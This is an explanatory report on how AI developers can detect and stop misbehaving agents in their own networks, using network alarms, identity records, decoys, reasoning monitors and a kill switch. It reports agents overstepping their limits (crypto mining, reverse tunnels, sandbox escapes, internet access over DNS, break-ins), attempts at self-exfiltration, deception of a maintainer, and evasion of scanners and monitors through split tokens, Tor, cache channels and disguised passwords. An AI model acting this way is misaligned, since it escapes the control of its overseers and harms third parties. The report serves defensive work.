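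The experiments differed from a lab in two other ways. The agents started on a machine where they could read the weights, whereas a lab's agent normally works in a sandbox and its weights are on separate inference servers. In the main experiments, the two "machines" were containers on one physical server, so the 119 gigabytes never had to cross a monitored boundary. Under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, a copy that took less than an hour in the tests would have taken 119 days.

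Earlier tests gave agents more help or tested the steps separately. Pan and colleagues got a 70% success rate in 2025 with a Qwen model that had direct access to the target, according to Air and colleagues. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published the same year, covered skills such as obtaining resources and staying on a machine, but never combined them in a single run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 types of task.

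*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It counts Pan and colleagues' study as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. The paper bases this assessment on those two studies, so it doesn't account for Air and colleagues' full sequence. It also notes that neither study showed a model replicating over a long period while finding resources and evading detection, which Air and colleagues didn't test either.

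### Do they try, and has one succeeded?

Models have tried to copy themselves in staged situations. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when under pressure to keep a service running.

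These experiments show that certain situations can trigger an attempt, but they don't measure how often those situations arise in ordinary work. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Neither the 2025 espionage campaign with Claude nor the July 2026 attack is a known case of successful self-exfiltration. In July, the agents used the outside storage account for credentials, attack files and responses from other services, which are all small compared with a model's weights. Taking the weights wouldn't have helped them pass their test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a sandbox in another incident that Air and colleagues mention, but the escape didn't involve copying weights.

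### Agents that weren't hiding from people

People usually learn about an AI's misconduct because it left traces, so known cases may be poor evidence about an AI that tries to leave none. Suppose careless agents and careful agents each cause ten incidents, and people discover 90% of the careless agents' incidents but only 10% of the careful agents'. Nine of the ten known cases would involve careless agents, even though careful agents caused half of the incidents. We can't determine the real number of careful agents from the known cases, and it could be zero.

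The July agents were careless in this sense. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to evade automated checks, but very rarely about how to avoid being noticed by people. OpenAI likewise found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". The strongest examples were mild, such as giving a malicious code change the title "CI diagnostics", or choosing a stolen account that looked established when asking for access to a dataset. These investigations could have missed careful deception. Wijk and colleagues admit that they would have had trouble noticing if the AI that read the transcripts for them had misled them.

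The agents' willingness to fool machines still matters because many defences against outgoing traffic are automated. When Hugging Face's scanner rejected files that contained a password, one agent planned to disguise the password. Another looked for relays whose addresses might pass for home internet connections, because Hugging Face had blocked the relays it had tried. An agent could treat a traffic alarm as another such obstacle without thinking about the person who reads the alerts.

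A careful AI would still have to send the same number of bytes. If it used only a tenth of a 1-gigabyte daily cap to avoid attention, sending 1 terabyte would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. This limit matters only if the AI needs to send out a lot of data. A careful AI could sabotage research without sending anything out, and the July attack gives little indication of how such an AI would behave.

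## Signals available when the agent is already inside

Network monitoring has caught misbehaving AI agents at least twice, during training runs at Alibaba and during tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both times, a network alarm alerted staff to a problem, and they identified it from the agents' recorded tool calls.

### A firewall alarm at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an open-source agent model. The model attempted tasks in sandboxes, and the training software rewarded successful attempts. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of forbidden traffic from the training servers. Some of it probed machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

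The developers first suspected a badly configured firewall or an outside hacker. But the alarms recurred in several runs at irregular times, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. The logs showed that the agent had, on its own initiative, used the training chips to mine cryptocurrency and opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address, though its tasks required neither. The human attackers used the same kind of connection in July 2025.

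A reverse tunnel lets someone outside send commands in. *Let It Flow* doesn't identify who, if anyone, was at the other end, so it's unclear whether this agent had an external controller.

Matching timestamps works best when few agents are running. Suppose an agent runs code 10% of the time, and ten alarms all fall within those periods. If the alarms had nothing to do with the agent, the chance of this would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if 1,000 such agents share one internet address, some agent is running code at almost every moment, so the alarms would coincide with agent activity even if no agent caused them. The developer then needs a separate address or identifier for each sandbox.

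### A Tor connection at the AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened when AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts to break into simulated networks in July 2026. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

On the morning of July 28, three days after the tests began, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

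Staff then used software and expert reviewers to search the records of all 122 runs. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long effort by a Mythos agent, which had invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting its code, but the maintainer refused.

Tor stood out because few programs in a test like this have a reason to use it. Much of the agents' other activity went through GitHub, an ordinary destination for anyone who writes software. One agent left public messages there offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The Mythos agent used Tor only to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and without them AISI might have noticed much later.

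### Two cases without a known alarm

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, meant to keep its hacking exercises off the internet and told the models they had no access. According to OpenAI (2026), a configuration mistake left the connection open. One exercise had a fictional target whose name happened to match a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website. Irregular reported this to OpenAI on July 29. OpenAI doesn't explain how Irregular noticed.

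The other case involved an OpenAI model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. The model was told to post the results only on Slack, the chat service, but the public benchmark's instructions were to open a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then published its method on GitHub.

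OpenAI attributes the discovery to its monitoring of a limited group of users, but it doesn't mention a specific alarm. The pull request was also public. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

### Six possible substitutes for C2 detection

A signal is good for detection if an agent can't easily avoid producing it, it is rare in normal use, and defenders monitor it. The table compares six signals on these criteria, all of which an AI developer could look for inside its own network.

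| Signal | Can an agent avoid it? | Is it rare in honest work? | Where can the developer record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused connections | Yes, by using a permitted service | Yes, if the sandbox has no software that connects by itself | At the sandbox's network boundary |
| Connections to other internal machines | Only if it doesn't need them | Depends on the agent's job | Inside the network |
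| Odd use of a shared service | Yes, if normal use is enough | Yes, for a service that agents should only read | On the service |
| Identity and credential requests | Not easily, if it needs more access | New administrators are rare, but logins aren't | In the identity system |
| Decoys | Yes, if it recognizes them or never meets them | Yes | On the decoy |
| Reasoning and tool calls | It can leave out reasoning but not tool calls | No, so the content has to be judged | Between the model and the sandbox |

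### Refused connections

A beacon detector has to estimate how unusual a series of connections is, whereas a default-deny firewall only has to check whether each destination is on the permitted list. If it isn't, the firewall refuses the connection and can raise an alarm after one attempt. Jitter, long sleep times and encryption don't affect this check.

A refusal shows that a program tried to connect, but not that an agent was misbehaving. If 50,000 sandboxes each contain a program that checks for updates at startup, they will produce 50,000 harmless refusals. The developer builds the sandboxes, so it can remove that program, which is much harder for a company to do on all its employees' laptops. Honest agents would still cause some refusals, for example by trying a search engine before they realize they have no internet access.

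A default-deny rule can also fail silently. Irregular's firewall reported no refusal because the connection went through. A developer can check for such mistakes by having a harmless program regularly attempt a forbidden connection and raising an alarm if it succeeds. OpenAI has been adding automated probes of its controls since the July attack.

### Why permitted services weaken default-deny

If a sandbox may use a DNS server, the firewall permits every request to that server. The defender then has to judge statistically whether a request is unusual, which default-deny was supposed to make unnecessary.

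An OpenAI agent exploited such a gap on September 20, 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent had to identify a blog post's author from a few clues, using a stored copy of the web.

1. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, so it tried other search engines directly. Those requests failed.
2. It tried to contact a public chatbot over the web. The company's proxy blocked the request.
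3. It found that the sandbox's DNS server could reach the public internet.
4. It used a public service that forwards questions from DNS lookups to a chatbot. The first attempts failed.
5. It raised its program's waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds and received an answer, that the capital of France is Paris.
6. It sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and four asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

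The agent had connections refused before it found the open route, and those refusals could have given an early warning. Once it used DNS, it sent so little traffic that a cap on outgoing data would not have helped. Ruffing and colleagues' DNS tunnelling detector needs 20 lookups under one domain before it can reach a verdict, and this agent sent only slightly more than 20 questions in all.

OpenAI has since limited DNS lookups to approved domains and record types, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). Each lookup is again either allowed or not, though a flaw in an approved domain's own service could still open a route out.

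The risk grows quickly with the number of permitted services. If each service independently has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets an agent reach the internet, the chance of at least one such flaw among *n* services is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

- 3 services: 27%
- 10 services: 65%
- 30 services: 96%

For capable agents, 10% is probably too low. After July, OpenAI closed many connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had its own agents attack the remaining ones. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying the agents found flaws in almost all of these services, which gave them limited internet access. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says none of the routes was easy to exploit while hiding from its monitors.

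OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after the September incident. It resumed on October 1 and now trains them without live internet access, on an "offline world" of stored web pages. Any contact these models make with the live internet is a violation, so OpenAI no longer has to judge whether a website is a plausible destination. But Diario TI notes that the system still has some outside connections, which OpenAI needs to run and monitor its experiments.

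### Traffic between internal machines

An agent that doesn't know the network has to explore it, as the ROME agent did when it probed internal machines. A port sweep also gave OpenAI an early warning on June 27, before the attack on Hugging Face. This signal is harder to avoid than contact with the internet, because an agent may need to explore the network even if everything it wants is inside the company.

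How rare it is for an agent to contact many machines depends on its job. An agent fixing one bug in a sandbox has no reason to contact hundreds, while one that manages servers may do so every hour. The developer can apply default-deny here too, by listing the few internal machines each sandbox may contact. In one small incident, OpenAI's long-running model found that a resource it expected was missing. It then logged in to other machines that belonged to its user and tried, unsuccessfully, to log in to some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI judged the behaviour to be of low severity, and its new monitor missed it in a replay. A network rule could have flagged the failed logins without interpreting the agent's intentions.

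Agents on the same physical machine may not need the network to communicate. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes a channel that OpenAI's test agents built from a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that several programs can share. One agent changes what is in the cache, and the other times how long its own data takes to load. A slow load can stand for 1 and a fast one for 0. This sends no packets, so a network log would not record the exchange. OpenAI responded by having its monitors check whether models are trying to collaborate, a check that relies on the agents' text and actions instead of their traffic.

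### Writing to a service meant for reading

The July agents kept their message board in Artifactory, OpenAI's package server. Sandboxes have to read from that server to install packages, so a list of permitted destinations couldn't have caught this. A list of permitted actions might have, because the agents also had to write to the server, which installing a package doesn't require.

The earliest write to that server in 2026 that OpenAI could confirm came from an agent on April 20. An alarm for any write by a sandbox would have gone off 82 days before Hugging Face's servers first leaked their secrets. After the outage in early July, OpenAI restricted the types of request that agents could send, but they could still create directories on the rebuilt server, which was enough to run the new message board.

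This signal works well only for services with a narrow purpose. Staff and honest agents write to a code repository or a shared drive all day, so a message hidden there would be much harder to find.

### Accounts and credentials

To get more access than its developer gave it, an agent needs a credential, and identity systems usually record who creates and uses one. On June 26, an agent exploited a flaw in Artifactory at 20:15 UTC to get administrator rights. By 20:37, agents had created two administrator accounts, one of them called "minizfe78". A package server rarely gets a new administrator, and hardly ever two within ten minutes. Yet OpenAI's description of the incident first mentions responders finding an unauthorized user during the outage on July 5, nine days later.

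Agents can avoid creating accounts by forging credentials, as they did on July 19. A defender could keep a list of every credential the server issues and flag the use of any credential not on it. That would catch a forgery, but not the credential from June 26, which the server had issued by mistake.

The agents still had to use their forged credentials, and their unusual requests set off the alarm that day. This makes identity records one of the better substitutes for C2 detection, at least against an agent that tries to gain more access. The records are much less useful if an agent can do harm with the access it already has, such as by inserting errors into research code.

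### Decoys

A decoy is a password, file or server that no legitimate program needs. The developer might store a fake administrator password next to the real ones and raise an alarm if anyone uses it. OpenAI's plan after the July attack includes such decoys.

Decoys cause almost no false alarms, but an agent may never touch one. If 1% of the passwords in a store are decoys, each password an agent tries at random has a 1% chance of being a decoy.

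| Passwords tried | Chance of using at least one decoy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Decoys therefore work best against agents that collect everything they can find, like those that read 956 of OpenAI's secrets in July. An agent that needs one particular password and knows its name would almost certainly avoid them. Agents that share notes could also warn each other about decoys they recognize.

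### Reasoning and tool calls

The record of an agent's reasoning and tool calls is the most complete signal, but harmful steps can look like ordinary work.

A check on single actions can fail, as one did with OpenAI's long-running model. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it because its command contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program rejoin them while running, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner. It explained this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI later added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

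OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes a broader monitoring system than the company had in July. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass suspicious cases to slower AI investigators, which examine the reasoning, the tool calls and the sequence as a whole. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed for the model use it covers.

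Checking runs in several stages helps with the base-rate problem. Suppose agents complete a million runs a day, of which ten are harmful, and each stage catches 95% of the harmful runs it examines. If the first stage wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, it passes about 10,000 of them to the second. If the second stage wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of those, staff get about ten false alarms and nine true ones. A beacon detector with the error rates in the earlier example would produce about 1,000 false alarms. The advantage shrinks if both stages make the same mistakes, which is likely if both rely on what the model writes.

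### How good is the monitoring?

OpenAI estimates that its new reasoning monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the attack, when it knew what the agents had done and how they described it. Its technical report gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor, and a monitor that raised an alarm about every agent would also have raised one before the break-in.

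An earlier alarm might not have stopped the attack, since staff let the test continue after one on June 27. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, because OpenAI declined to give two members of Congress the July logs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

The September incident is better evidence, because the monitor had to catch something new while it was happening. It detected the agent's use of DNS in less than 15 minutes. But this is one success with an agent that was trying to finish its task, and it doesn't show how many other incidents the monitor missed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. Their review covered OpenAI's monitoring as it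 stood before July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

These signals depend partly on models writing down what they intend to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits the plan. OpenAI now measures monitorability during training and before it releases a model.

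The November post also says that OpenAI changes its mix of protections as a model moves from research to use by employees and then to customers, with a safety review required before each move. In research, when OpenAI knows least about a model's behaviour, it relies most on sandboxes and monitoring. Virtual machines separate the agents' work from the underlying computers, and a further barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. OpenAI monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools.

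### From an alarm to a stop

In September, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert, but the automatic shutdown didn't work. Staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. At one question every 19 seconds, the agent could have sent more than 470 questions in that time.

OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central service that controls whether a job may keep using a model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that each job has an identifier, which the inference server checks with Control Room before generating text. Once someone orders a stop, the job stops receiving output from the model within 35 seconds. Programs the agent has already started may keep running. An implant like the one on Hugging Face's servers could still check for commands every five seconds,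 but the stopped agent couldn't write any new ones.

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order. Before that, staff can take up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The monitor can also order a stop without waiting for a person, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If Control Room breaks down or someone attacks it, the inference servers block every request until it recovers, so an agent can't escape control by disabling it. An agent could still try to run a copy of the model on a server that doesn't check with Control Room, and OpenAI continually searches its systems for models running that way.
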